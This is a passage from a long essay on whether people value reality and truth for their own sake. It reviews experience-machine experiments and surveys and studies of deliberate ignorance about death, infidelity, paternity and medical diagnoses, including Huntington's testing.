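Status quo bias also doesn't easily explain the people who left. If people were attached only to what was familiar, almost everyone should have stayed in the machine, just as almost everyone stays out of it in Nozick's version. Yet 41% were prepared to leave for a life unlike their own, when all they were promised was that it was real. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but it is at least as plausible that they wanted their lives to be real and that status quo bias kept others from leaving. Rowland (2017) makes a related objection in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, arguing that De Brigard's reversal makes the bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

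De Brigard (2025) restates his case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds risk aversion as another possible explanation. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. The parallel is doubtful, because these users know they are in a simulation and most of the people they meet there are real. Their satisfaction suggests that people can do without physical surroundings, but not that they are content to be deceived.

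Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his version, a stranger named Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say which choice was best for Boris himself, ignoring effects on others and assuming that the machines always work. Of 77 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

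He built the Boris case in stages, and his later presentation shows how much each stage contributed to the difference of about 40 points. Clearing up irrelevant features of Nozick's story added 16 points to the machine's support. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. An earlier run with 217 students also found a 12-point gap for this last change. This change, the direct correction for status quo bias, therefore accounts for less than a third of the difference. Choosing for a stranger may also remove some of the bias, since the person answering isn't giving up their own life, but the remaining 16 points would still need another explanation.

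### Losing the people one knows

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard had mistaken a reasonable preference for a bias. Somebody who leaves the machine loses everyone they know, and it isn't irrational to want to keep one's husband or friends. The comparison with mugs therefore fails, because a woman who won't swap her husband for a slightly more agreeable stranger isn't being inconsistent, unlike a student who won't swap a mug for a chocolate bar they would like better. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that this explanation fits his own results as well as De Brigard's. When Smith asked a more varied group of people in two countries about a version that stressed having to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine.

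In the version of Weijers's story that 58% of the online workers refused, each machine serves one person, who would meet only simulated, "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. Weijers gave 101 other people the same story, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and that there would be no more contact with any of them. In this group, 68% thought it best for themselves to plug in, compared with 42% in the first. It seems that many people want to stay in reality to be with particular people, and that reality appeals to them much less once those people have gone.

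This supports Smith against De Brigard, but it doesn't help the hedonist much. The machine offers the experience of being with one's friends, only better. A person who turns it down to keep their real friends cares about something that makes no difference to how their life feels. Hedonism about wellbeing would be easier to defend if people refused out of simple inertia. However, the 68% accepted simulated company once real company was no longer available, so few of them can have thought that no amount of pleasure could make up for living in an illusion.

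The answers may also depend on how people's lives are going. Among the 140 people, those who had felt more depressed in the past week were more inclined to plug in, as were those more interested in virtual reality. Weijers warns that these findings could be due to chance, because he tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Two equally happy lives

Rowland thinks that the Boris case is not a fair test of hedonism, because life in the machine was far more enjoyable than life outside. Someone can believe that reality is good for Boris but that a large gain in pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco, as one would expect if they were weighing reality against pleasure. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions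 and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, argues more generally that people who answer these questions are calculating pay-offs and trade-offs, which would explain why their answers change so much between versions.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 online workers. This time 73 of them, just over 90%, said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

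Weijers and Nicholls reply that reality is now a "freebie", because a person can choose it without giving up any happiness. Nobody should be completely certain that only experience matters, and anyone with the slightest doubt has a reason to choose the real life. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that hedonism is true, scores both lives at 70 for happiness, and thinks that reality adds another 10 if hedonism is false. The real life is then worth 70 + 0.01 × 10 = 70.1 to her, and the other life 70, so she chooses the real life even though she is almost certain of hedonism. The same objection applies to the deceived businessman, whose life is exactly as happy as that of the man with the loving family.

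Rowland also gave participants no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But when he asked them to explain their answers, only one of the 73 would have preferred a "makes no difference" option. Most described reality as mattering in itself, so they don't seem to have been hedging against a small chance that hedonism is false. The freebie problem does more damage to claims about *how much* reality matters, because a tiny amount of value would be enough to produce Rowland's result.

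Rowland set the hedonic value of reality at zero, but the painful-and-useless test requires it to be negative. Weijers and Nicholls suggest a better design, in which people rate two finished lives from 1 to 10. One man spent his whole life in a machine and was very happy, and the other lived in reality and was only slightly happy. Participants could rate the lives equally, and anyone who rated the real one higher would be choosing it despite its considerably lower happiness.

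### From what people choose to what is good for them

Even an unbiased survey would only measure what people prefer or believe. According to Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, Nozick never meant to argue from what people want. Nozick wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". On this reading, his question about whether you would plug in is meant only to make vivid the thought that plugging in would not be *best* for a person. The Happier Lives Institute takes people's aversion to the machine as support for desire theories of wellbeing, but Nozick wanted his example to count against those theories too.

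Bramble's reading deals with distrust of the machine fairly well. Even a hedonist might refuse to plug in for fear of a power cut or of fanatics storming the building. But we can set aside the choice to plug in and ask whether a flawless machine would be best for someone whom others connected in their sleep. Bramble thinks most people still say no. The surveys about Boris come close to this, since participants judge what is best for another person in a machine that always works. They are also the surveys in which the answers depend most on how much pleasure is at stake.

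Hedonists can reply that the judgement is unreliable. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral views influence it. A real scientist's discoveries help other people, unlike a simulated scientist's, so readers may call the real life better for the scientist when they mean that it is better for the world. Matthew Silverstein argues that people learn to want contact with reality because wanting it usually makes them happier, and that this desire then shapes their intuitions even in the rare case where an illusion would be more pleasant. Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive and so left more descendants.

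These explanations may be right, but it is hard to apply them only to the beliefs that hedonists want to discredit. Evolution presumably also influenced our conviction that pain is bad for us. Bramble asks Silverstein and Crisp to say which intuitions about wellbeing can still be trusted if their explanations are right, and how exactly a desire for reality turns into a belief that reality is good for people in general. He finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, although he doubts that he has any basic desire for contact with reality.

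Fred Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism that can accept the common judgement. On his "truth-adjusted" view, pleasure adds more to a person's life when they take pleasure in something true, so the deceived businessman's pleasure in his wife's love is worth less than it would be if she loved him. This keeps the idea that only pleasure is good for people, but gives up the part of hedonism that matters for comforting illusions, the claim that two lives that feel identical are equally good.

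Economists face a similar problem when they treat choices as a measure of welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied decisions in which the act of choosing causes guilt, pride or anxiety. In a laboratory experiment on dividing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, they found that methods based on choice alone mismeasured welfare. Somebody might likewise refuse the experience machine because saying yes would feel frightening or shameful, just as some people avoid a dentist who would do them good. People also make mistakes in predicting how they will feel. Bernheim and colleagues found that reported happiness and satisfaction did not capture everything that mattered to welfare either. Using happiness to judge the experience machine would also beg the question, since hedonists and their critics disagree about whether happiness is all that matters.

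### Wanting a real life without wanting the truth

A person can care about reality and still not want to *know* a painful truth. Three possible lives for Kagan's businessman show how:

| | Does his family love him? | What does he believe? | How does he feel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loved** | Yes | That they love him | Happy |
| **Deceived** | No | That they love him | Happy |
| **Undeceived** | No | That they don't | Miserable |

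Kagan's case compares a man whose family loves him with one who is deceived into thinking his does. Learning the truth would not make the deceived man's family love him. He would still be unloved, but he would know it. Someone can consistently think it best to be loved, second best to be unloved and deceived, and worst to be unloved and know it. They reject hedonism, because they think love matters even when it makes no difference to experience, but they would still choose the comforting illusion. Only someone who would rather know they are unloved than be deceived prefers the painful truth, and even they may want it for practical reasons, such as being able to leave the marriage or change their will.

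The experience machine has the same limitation. People who refuse to plug in keep their true beliefs, but they also keep their real friends and do things instead of only seeming to do them. Some of the resistance may have nothing to do with illusion. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure but no simulated world, and so no false picture of the world. Only 5.3% called this a good future to aim for.

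An economics experiment comes closer to separating the desire for truth from other desires. Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose for themselves, but people normally know whether they got what they chose, so their beliefs match the outcome. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte had participants choose for others, whose beliefs could differ from the facts. Of the participants, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as dependent only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality. The average participant also valued the other person's having accurate beliefs. But people may be more willing to give others the truth than to face it themselves.

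## Surveys of what people say they would want to know

Researchers have asked representative samples, online workers and hospital visitors whether they would want to know painful truths about themselves. The share who would rather not know ranges from about 6% for a chronic illness to about 90% for the date of their death.

### Death, divorce and Christmas presents

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero named their paper after Cassandra, the princess in Greek myth who foresaw her own death and could do nothing about it. They hired a survey company to interview 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, face to face in their homes. Each sample matched the country's population in age, gender, region and size of settlement, and the interviewers did not know what the researchers expected to find. Five of the ten questions were about bad events and five were about pleasant or neutral ones. The researchers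 left out questions whose answers could only benefit people, such as winning lottery numbers, and questions about medical tests, which others had already studied.

| Would you want to know ... | Germany: "no" | Spain: "no" |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% | 84.0% |
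| as a newly-wed, whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| the result of a recorded football match you are still watching? | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% | 44.6% |
| whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| the sex of your unborn child? | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Only 4.2% of the Germans said they would want to know when they will die, and 8.2% were uncertain. More of them, 13.5%, said they would want to know about a divorce, but nobody was recorded as uncertain on that question. The two questions might have produced similar answers if the people who were uncertain about the date of their death had also had to choose.

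Just 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question. These figures leave out people who want every painful truth but enjoy surprises, because some questions asked about having a friend give away the football score or knowing one's Christmas presents in advance. The share of people who consistently prefer the truth could therefore be higher than one in a hundred.

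The sapphire question has a different problem. The buyer paid €2,000 for the stone and can't return it or complain, and a test costs €50. Some people may have refused the test because they had better uses for the €50.

People who refused one fact about death usually refused the others. Among the Germans, answers about the time and cause of one's own death correlated at 0.83 (where 1 would be perfect agreement), and answers about one's own death and a partner's correlated at 0.67. The correlations with the divorce question were only about 0.3, and those among the five pleasant or neutral questions averaged 0.14. So people may have a general attitude to hearing about death, but there is little sign of a general preference for not knowing.

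Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also tested the predictions of their regret theory. They measured risk aversion by offering participants a choice between a sure gain and an even chance of €100 or nothing. Anyone who would accept, say, a sure €40 counted as risk averse, since the lottery was worth €50 on average. Risk-averse participants refused to know more often than risk-seeking ones on all ten questions, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. When risk aversion was measured with losses instead, they refused more often on nine questions, and the average difference was 3.2 points. People who had bought optional insurance also refused more often in 33 of 40 comparisons, covering four kinds of policy and ten questions, with average differences between 1.8 and 4.1 points. These comparisons are far from independent, because the same people answered all ten questions and many held several policies,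 so the count is weaker evidence than it seems.

Older participants were more likely to prefer not knowing. Of those over 50, 92.3% would not want to know when their partner will die, compared with 87.3% of those aged 18 to 35. The older group was also more likely not to want to know about divorce (89.2% versus 83.1%) and life after death (53.9% versus 46.1%). The difference was smallest for the date of one's own death (87.8% versus 86.3%), and it disappeared once the researchers took other characteristics into account.

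Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero read this as support for their prediction that people are more likely to avoid knowing about an event as it gets closer. The divorce result doesn't fit that reading well. The question asked everyone to imagine being newly married, so a 60-year-old was no closer to the imagined divorce than a 25-year-old. Something else about older people must explain at least that difference, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate closeness to an event from age itself.

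Regular churchgoers were more likely to want to know about most things, which the regret theory does not predict. The gap was wide for life after death. Of those who attended at least four services a month, 36.1% would not want to know, compared with 54.2% of those who attended none. Perhaps the churchgoers were confident that they would like the answer.

### Thirteen scenarios and the effect of age

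Hertwig, Woike and Schupp (2021) looked more closely at age in *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance*. Interviewers visited 2,005 people across Germany and read them 13 scenarios, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 1,910 aged 21 to 99. For each scenario, people could answer only that they would want to know or that they would prefer not to.

| Scenario | Men who prefer not to know | Women who prefer not to know |
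|---|---|---|
| The exact date of your death | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| The gender and appearance of a musician auditioning behind a screen | 69.6% | 74.2% |
| How faithful your future spouse was in earlier relationships | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| Whether a god-like entity exists | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Whether a relative who has just died belonged to a Nazi organisation | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Whether you carry a gene for an incurable disease | 53.4% | 53.0% |
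| How large your colleagues' bonuses are | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| Whether you have eaten horsemeat sold as beef | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| What a dictatorship you live under does to a persecuted minority | 38.9% | 47.8% |
| Your genetic risk of various diseases | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Whether friends or family spied on you for the Stasi, the East German secret police | 35.7% | 41.2% |
| How many new restaurants fail, when you want to open one | 35.9% | 36.6% |
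| Whether an antique statue you bought is authentic | 21.7% | 20.9% |

People answered the question about their date of death almost as they had in the Cassandra survey, but they refused to know far less often in every other scenario. The median refusal rate across the scenarios was 51%. Only 1.2% of people wanted to know in every scenario, and 2.8% in none.

About 21% of respondents turned down a free examination of the statue by an expert friend, while 49% of the Germans in the earlier survey would not pay €50 to test the sapphire. The questions differ in other ways too, but much of the apparent preference for ignorance about the sapphire may have been reluctance to spend the money.

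Age was the strongest predictor of refusing, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people. Each extra year of age went with a rise of 0.28 percentage points in the share of scenarios a person refused, so a typical 25-year-old would refuse 43% of them and a typical 75-year-old 57%. People who scored higher on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes receptiveness to new ideas, refused less. How willing people said they were to take risks made no difference once the analysis included age and personality. That counts somewhat against the regret theory, but Hertwig and colleagues measured risk attitudes with a single self-report question instead of a choice between gambles.

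Hertwig and colleagues suggest that older people avoid information that might be upsetting in order to protect their mood. Other studies have found that older people pay more attention to pleasant material than younger people do, and remember more of it. People of all ages answered alike in the musician scenario, where the reason for not knowing is fairness and emotions matter less, which supports this explanation a little.

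Another possible explanation is that older people have less time left to use what they learn. The two oldest groups differed most from the youngest on the two genetic tests, where time matters a great deal. But according to the online supplement, *Choosing Not to Know*, the scenario about the incurable disease asked everybody to imagine being in their early thirties. Lack of time could explain older people's answers to that scenario only if they ignored the instruction, as they may well have done. The differences could also be generational. A question about a relative's Nazi past means something different to a person born in 1935 than to one born in 1990, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of aging from that of being born earlier.

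The Nazi scenario also comes close to testing whether people want knowledge that is both painful and useless. The relative is dead and never spoke about that time, and only his diaries and other papers could settle the matter. About 46% would want to know, although they could do very little with the answer. This is some evidence that people value knowledge for itself, since usefulness can hardly explain their choice. But they may have been hoping for relief, because the papers could clear the relative and respondents were not told that anyone had reason to suspect him.

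### Does a questionnaire predict what people do?

Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020), in *Measuring Information Preferences*, built a questionnaire to measure how far a person seeks or avoids information that might be unpleasant but useful. Their Information Preferences Scale has 13 items. Eleven describe a situation involving health, money or what other people think of you, such as these:

- Your answers at a medical check-up allow the doctor to estimate how long you will live.
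- You put your retirement savings in one fund ten years ago, and could see what you would have now if you had chosen the other.
- Other participants in a psychology study have rated how attractive you are.

The last two items are about the person's general attitude to painful information. People answer each item on a four-point scale, from definitely not wanting to know to definitely wanting to know.

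Ho and colleagues gave the scale to three samples of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first sample, about 32% of all answers were refusals. People most often refused to learn how the other retirement fund had performed (51%). When 499 people in the second sample retook the questionnaire four weeks later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.64, which suggests a fairly stable trait. But people who avoided information about their health did not always avoid information about their money. Age made no difference in the first sample, but this is weak evidence against the German findings because the sample had only 380 people, with an average age of 35.

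The third study, with 1,459 people, compared the scale with real decisions. Participants took part in two sessions, two weeks apart, and filled in the questionnaire in one of them. In each session they could choose whether to visit a website with information that might be unwelcome. Some sites estimated their retirement income or their risk of burnout. Others covered the pay gap between men and women in their occupation, the effects of climate change where they lived, or how many false claims President Trump had made.

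People who scored one point higher on the four-point scale were about 12 percentage points more likely to look. A rival questionnaire that used general statements, such as "I would rather not know how others perceive me", did not predict these decisions, so asking about concrete situations seems to predict behavior better. Even so, the scale explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in what people did, and it did not predict who would look at the retirement calculator.

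Far more people avoided the websites than avoided the hypothetical information in the questionnaire. Depending on the topic and the session, between 37% and 87% declined to visit, whereas no questionnaire item had a refusal rate above 44% in that sample. Online workers are paid by the task, and looking at a website takes time. The site with the highest refusal rate used an algorithm to judge people's trustworthiness and personality from a photograph, which many people would refuse to protect their privacy. Dread is therefore probably not the main reason people avoided the websites. A low score on the scale may be decent evidence that somebody dislikes unpleasant information, but declining to visit a website is much weaker evidence.

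### Partners and paternity

People give especially varied answers about their partners. In one of the German scenarios, you overhear a conversation the day before your wedding about how faithful your future spouse was in earlier relationships. About 56% said they would rather not know. This was the only scenario in which men were clearly more reluctant than women to find out.

Price, Shepperd and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding information about one's romantic partner*, asked people what they would prefer not to learn about a current or past partner. They report that 51% of respondents wished to avoid information about the partner's sexual history or infidelity, but it is unclear whether this means 51% of the whole sample. According to Slice, a Canadian lifestyle website, only about 35% of participants in the first study said there was anything about their partner that they preferred not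 to know. If the 51% refers to those people, about 18% of the sample wanted to avoid this subject. The figure also combines infidelity with ordinary sexual history, and a woman who does not want to hear about her husband's former girlfriends may still want to hear about a current one. In a second study, people who were older or more insecure in their relationships wanted to avoid more information. The most common subjects to avoid were again sexual history and infidelity, along with the partner's prejudices.

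Other figures suggest that most people want to know about infidelity. One of them, sometimes given as 77%, seems to come from Michael Slepian, a psychologist who studies secrets. He puts it at three-fourths in the Columbia Magazine interview *Are Your Deepest, Darkest Secrets Keeping You Down?* Slepian had asked people in committed relationships to suppose that their partner had cheated once, in a total lapse of judgement, and would never do it again. People might answer differently about a long affair, which would be both more painful to discover and more useful to know about.

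Most unfaithful partners do not confess. A third of the people Slepian surveyed admitted being unfaithful at some point, according to Tufts Now's *Keeping Secrets Can Make You Sick* (2022). Of these, a third said they would always keep it hidden and another third had told somebody other than their partner, which leaves a third who had told their partner.

In a study described by Purdue University, people who actually suspected a partner of infidelity, rather than imagining it, most often responded by talking to their partner. The second most common response was avoidance, which included not looking for clues and pretending that nothing was wrong.

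Men can now find out whether a child is biologically theirs by having a hair from the child tested. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero report further answers from the Cassandra surveys in *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024). Among childless men, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order a paternity test if they had a three-year-old, but only 4% of fathers in each country said they had ever done so. Sales figures suggest that the fathers were honest, since German companies sell roughly 30,000 tests a year, enough for 4% to 5% of newborns.

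Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero conclude that 96% of fathers did not want to know whether they were their child's biological father. They argue that the fathers can't have thought the risk negligible, because the Germans in the survey estimated on average that about 10% of fathers are mistaken about this, and the Spaniards about 20%. (Studies of the general population put the true rate at about 1% to 3%.) But a man can think that many other men are deceived and still be sure of his own wife. If he has no doubts, he thinks he already has the answer, so he hasn't chosen ignorance over an answer he cares about.

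Asking for a test may also damage the relationship. Among mothers in Germany, 57% said they would agree because they had nothing to hide, 30% would agree but take offence, and 13% would refuse or threaten to leave, compared with 25% in Spain. Most of the childless men who would order a test said they would not tell their partner, though secret testing is illegal in Germany.

The gap between 38% and 4% has several possible explanations. The researchers think fathers avoid the answer because they are closer to the possible regret. Childless men may also have been imagining a wife in the abstract, while fathers were thinking of a woman they trusted. The questions differed too, since childless men were asked what they would do and fathers what they had done. A better comparison would be to ask fathers whether they would want to know the answer if a stranger could tell them in secret.

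### Diagnoses

Most people say they want the truth about illness. *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News* (Basheikh, 2021) reports interviews with 500 patients and companions at a hospital in Jeddah. Of these, 94.2% would want to know if they had a chronic disease with complications, and 81.8% would want to know if they had an incurable disease.

They were less willing to tell others, and only 69.0% would tell a close relative about the relative's own incurable disease. The most common reasons for telling were to let the patient take part in treatment decisions and to help them cope. The most common reason for not telling was fear of the psychological and social effects.

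More than half of the Saudi respondents were between 18 and 25, almost half worked or studied in the medical field, and the researchers excluded people with cancer or a terminal illness. Younger people and those in the medical field were also the most in favour of disclosure, so the figures for the whole population may be lower. Still, the Alzheimer's Association found that nearly the same share of older Americans, 79%, wanted to know about Alzheimer's before it affected their lives. In all three of Ho and colleagues' samples, about 80% would want to know if they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's.

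### Why people want a diagnosis but not a date of death

Comparisons within the same sample suggest that the possibility of treatment has a noticeable but fairly small effect on whether people want to know about a disease. In Jeddah, 12 percentage points fewer people wanted to know about an incurable disease than about a chronic one. In Germany, refusals were also about 12 points higher for an incurable disease than for a genetic test covering conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, which people can do something about. The usefulness of the information therefore can't account for most of the gap between the 82% in Jeddah who would want to hear that they had an incurable disease and the 4% in Germany who would want to know when they will die.

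Certainty probably accounts for more. In Ho and colleagues' samples, only 21% to 44% would refuse an estimate of their life expectancy, while about 90% of Germans would refuse the exact date of their death. The samples differ, but the gap is very large. An estimate leaves room for hope. It is also more useful, because a person who hears that they will probably die at 70 can stop smoking and try to live longer, whereas a person who knows the exact date can't change it. The same is true of the divorce question, since a couple who know for certain that their marriage will fail may be able to reduce their legal costs but can't prevent the outcome.

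Timing matters because people have to live with what they learn. A 40-year-old who finds out that they will die at 75 may think about that date for 35 years. Somebody with an incurable disease will often find out soon even if the doctor doesn't tell them. If symptoms would reveal the truth in six months, a doctor who says nothing spares the patient at most six months of distress and takes away six months in which they could have prepared.

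The German scenarios give little evidence that people are generally more willing to learn about the past or present than about the future. Leaving out the musician and the god-like entity, the average refusal rate is about 45% for the seven scenarios about the past or present and about 44% for the three about the future that don't give a date of death. The date of death is the exception, and it is the only one of these scenarios that offers exact and unalterable knowledge of a future event.

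A fact that already holds may matter more to people when somebody else knows it. Slepian's participants had to suppose that their partner had been unfaithful, and Basheikh's that they had the disease. They chose between hearing the truth and being the only person who did not know it. In the Cassandra surveys and the German scenarios, people chose whether to find out which answer was true, and the answer could have been a good one.

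About three quarters of respondents wanted to know of a partner's infidelity, and about four fifths wanted to know of an incurable disease. This suggests that people don't care only about how the answer would make them feel, because they would then be more reluctant to hear news like this, which is certain to be bad, than news that might bring relief. Similarly, when one of the general items in Ho and colleagues' scale asked about bad things that other people know about their lives, between 62% and 68% did not say they would prefer to stay ignorant.

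This may show that people want to know the truth for its own sake, or at least that they hate living in a comforting illusion that someone else maintains, but a serious alternative explanation is that they would find the information useful. A better test would be to ask whether they would want to know about the infidelity of a partner who has since died, because they could do less with the information.

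### From answers to choices

Even a well-designed question about an imaginary choice can't reproduce the fear that comes with a real one. The neuropsychologist Nancy Wexler spent her career studying the genetics of Huntington's disease, which had killed her mother and four other relatives. Hertwig and colleagues quote her as saying that she and her sister had intended to take the genetic test once it existed. But both began having nightmares, and neither took it. If surveyed before the test existed, both would have said they wanted to know.

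The answers may also depend on what people are willing to admit. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *Why People Are Good at Avoiding Unpleasant Information*, participants chose between restaurants, only one of which listed calories on its menu. When they could avoid the calorie information without acknowledging why, 44% chose the restaurant that did not list them, compared with 33% otherwise. In a survey, people can't express a preference for not knowing without admitting to it. They can respectably say that they don't want to know the date of their death, but if they say they would rather not hear about a tumour or an affair, they risk looking cowardly or naive. Embarrassment could therefore explain some of the difference in answers to these questions.

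People sometimes behave as they say they would. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Boston hospital where staff asked parents just before an ultrasound whether they wanted to know their baby's sex. 42% did not, about the same as the 40% in the German survey. But learning a baby's sex is rarely painful, so this is weak evidence of how people respond to bad news. The Stasi files could contain bad news, but people's behavior there is harder to interpret. About 38% of Hertwig and colleagues' participants said they would rather not know whether friends or family had spied on them. Of the East Germans who believed they had a file, more than half never read it, according to an estimate that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite. Some were afraid of what they would find out about people they loved, and others may just never have got round to applying.

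## What people do when real information is on offer

Many people who say they want to know something turn down the chance to find out. Alder, Young and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia*, asked psychology undergraduates in New Zealand whether they would want to know if they were at risk of schizophrenia, and 81% said yes. The researchers then invited the students to book a screening with a clinical psychologist, which would be free, confidential and at a convenient time. Only 11% accepted. (The screening did not exist, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

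Part of the gap arises because the first question asked whether students would want the answer if they could have it, while the second asked them to spend time talking to a psychologist about their mental health. A student who thought schizophrenia unlikely could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second. Distrust of the test explains the gap less well, because students on average rated psychological screening for schizophrenia as more than moderately accurate.

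A similar gap seems to exist outside universities. About 80% of the people in Ho and colleagues' samples said they would want to know if they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's. But *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) cites a study in which researchers contacted people with a family history of the disease and found that only 25% were interested in genetic testing.

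Records of real decisions have a clear advantage over surveys because the people in them had to live with what they learned. But a record of who took a test rarely includes anyone's reasons. Jaaniste, Mohammed and Cowan (2025), in *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, use the term "passive avoidance" for staying ignorant by doing nothing, such as not asking the doctor a question. They point out that it is hard to identify without knowing the person's intention. Someone might miss an appointment because they dreaded the result, couldn't afford the journey, distrusted the clinic or feared meeting a neighbour in the waiting room.

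### How common medical avoidance is

The largest collection of evidence is *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025). It combined 92 studies and six datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to.

| Disease | Share avoiding or likely to avoid | 95% confidence interval |
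|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes** | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| **Cancer** | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| **HIV** | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| **Huntington's disease** | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | 41% | 2% to 81% |

We would expect this order if people avoid information more when they can do less with it, since diabetes is manageable but Huntington's and Alzheimer's are incurable. But the intervals overlap, so the ranking could easily change with more data. The Alzheimer's figure is almost worthless by itself because it comes from three studies with 251 participants in all, and it is compatible with anything from nearly everyone wanting to know to four in five people refusing.

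The 30% figure also combines different measures. Some studies counted people who refused a test, stayed away from doctors or never returned for a result. Others asked people how likely they were to avoid information, or whether they would rather not know. If Alder and colleagues' students are typical, stated intentions make avoidance look rarer than it is. Counts of uncollected results may make it look more common, since they include people who forgot or had no transport. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, calls a deliberate choice not to know only "one possibility" in the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*.

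Offer and colleagues also looked at which people avoid information. Perceived stigma was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.36, although this estimate comes from only three studies. People who felt overloaded with information also avoided more of it (0.26). People avoided less if they felt able to manage their health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). Gender made no difference on average, nor did race and ethnicity in the American studies that compared white people with others.

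Dread seems surprisingly unimportant in these results. Avoidance had a correlation of only 0.14 with anxiety and, on average, none with how threatened people felt by the disease, though individual studies of perceived threat found correlations from −0.42 to 0.28. One explanation is that a greater threat makes the information more frightening, which encourages avoidance, but also more useful, which discourages it. Which effect is stronger could vary by disease.

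In the German surveys, older people were more likely to prefer not knowing, but in the meta-analysis they avoided medical information very slightly less (−0.05). Perhaps older people see doctors so often that they find medical information harder to avoid, even if they would rather not know.

### Who counts as declining a Huntington's test

Huntington's disease, which killed Nancy Wexler's mother, causes involuntary movements, mental decline and eventually death. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show almost for certain whether someone will develop the disease. It can't show exactly when, and there is no cure.

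Published estimates of the share of people who decline this test range from 23% to over 90%, mainly because researchers have calculated that share from different groups of people.

| Who could have taken the test | Place and period | Share who did not |
|---|---|---|
| People who applied for it at one clinic | Leiden, Netherlands, 1987–97 | 23% |
| People who requested it at one centre | Germany, 1993–2009 | About 50% |
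| People at risk in registers and medical records | Slovenia, 1997–2007 | 55% |
| Everyone at 50% risk, by estimate | United Kingdom, 1994–2014 | 83% |
| People who knew their risk and were untested when the study began | United States and Canada, ten years from 1999 | About 93% |

The Leiden applicants had already decided that they probably wanted to know. Only 15% withdrew, and some of the others who weren't tested had different reasons, such as symptoms that required a neurologist. Offer and colleagues' estimate of 40% has a similar problem. It comes from six studies with about 1,100 participants, and at least one of those studies counted only people who had come for genetic counselling.

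The British figure comes from *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016), which used records of 9,407 tests from all 23 centres that offer them. No register lists everybody at risk, so the researchers estimated the number. They assumed that 12.3 adults in every 100,000 have the disease and that there are 4.2 people at 50% risk for each of them, then added those who became eligible during the study. On these assumptions, 17.4% of people at risk took the test. Other plausible assumptions gave figures between 13.7% and 26.8%, so it seems safe to conclude that most people at risk remain untested.

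However, many of these people did not choose ignorance. Some don't know that a relative has the disease, so they don't know there is anything to test for. Others would have to travel to several counselling sessions or take time off work. Testing may also have financial consequences. According to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease*, British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive test if a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover. Someone who declines the test for that reason may be willing to learn the result but not to share it with an insurer.

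The North American study is better evidence of deliberate ignorance, because all 1,001 participants knew they were at risk. About 7% took the test in the following ten years, including some who already had symptoms. Oster and colleagues, who analysed the data, note that testing is about as rare among people at risk in general, which suggests that the study did not greatly exaggerate avoidance by admitting only people who were still untested.

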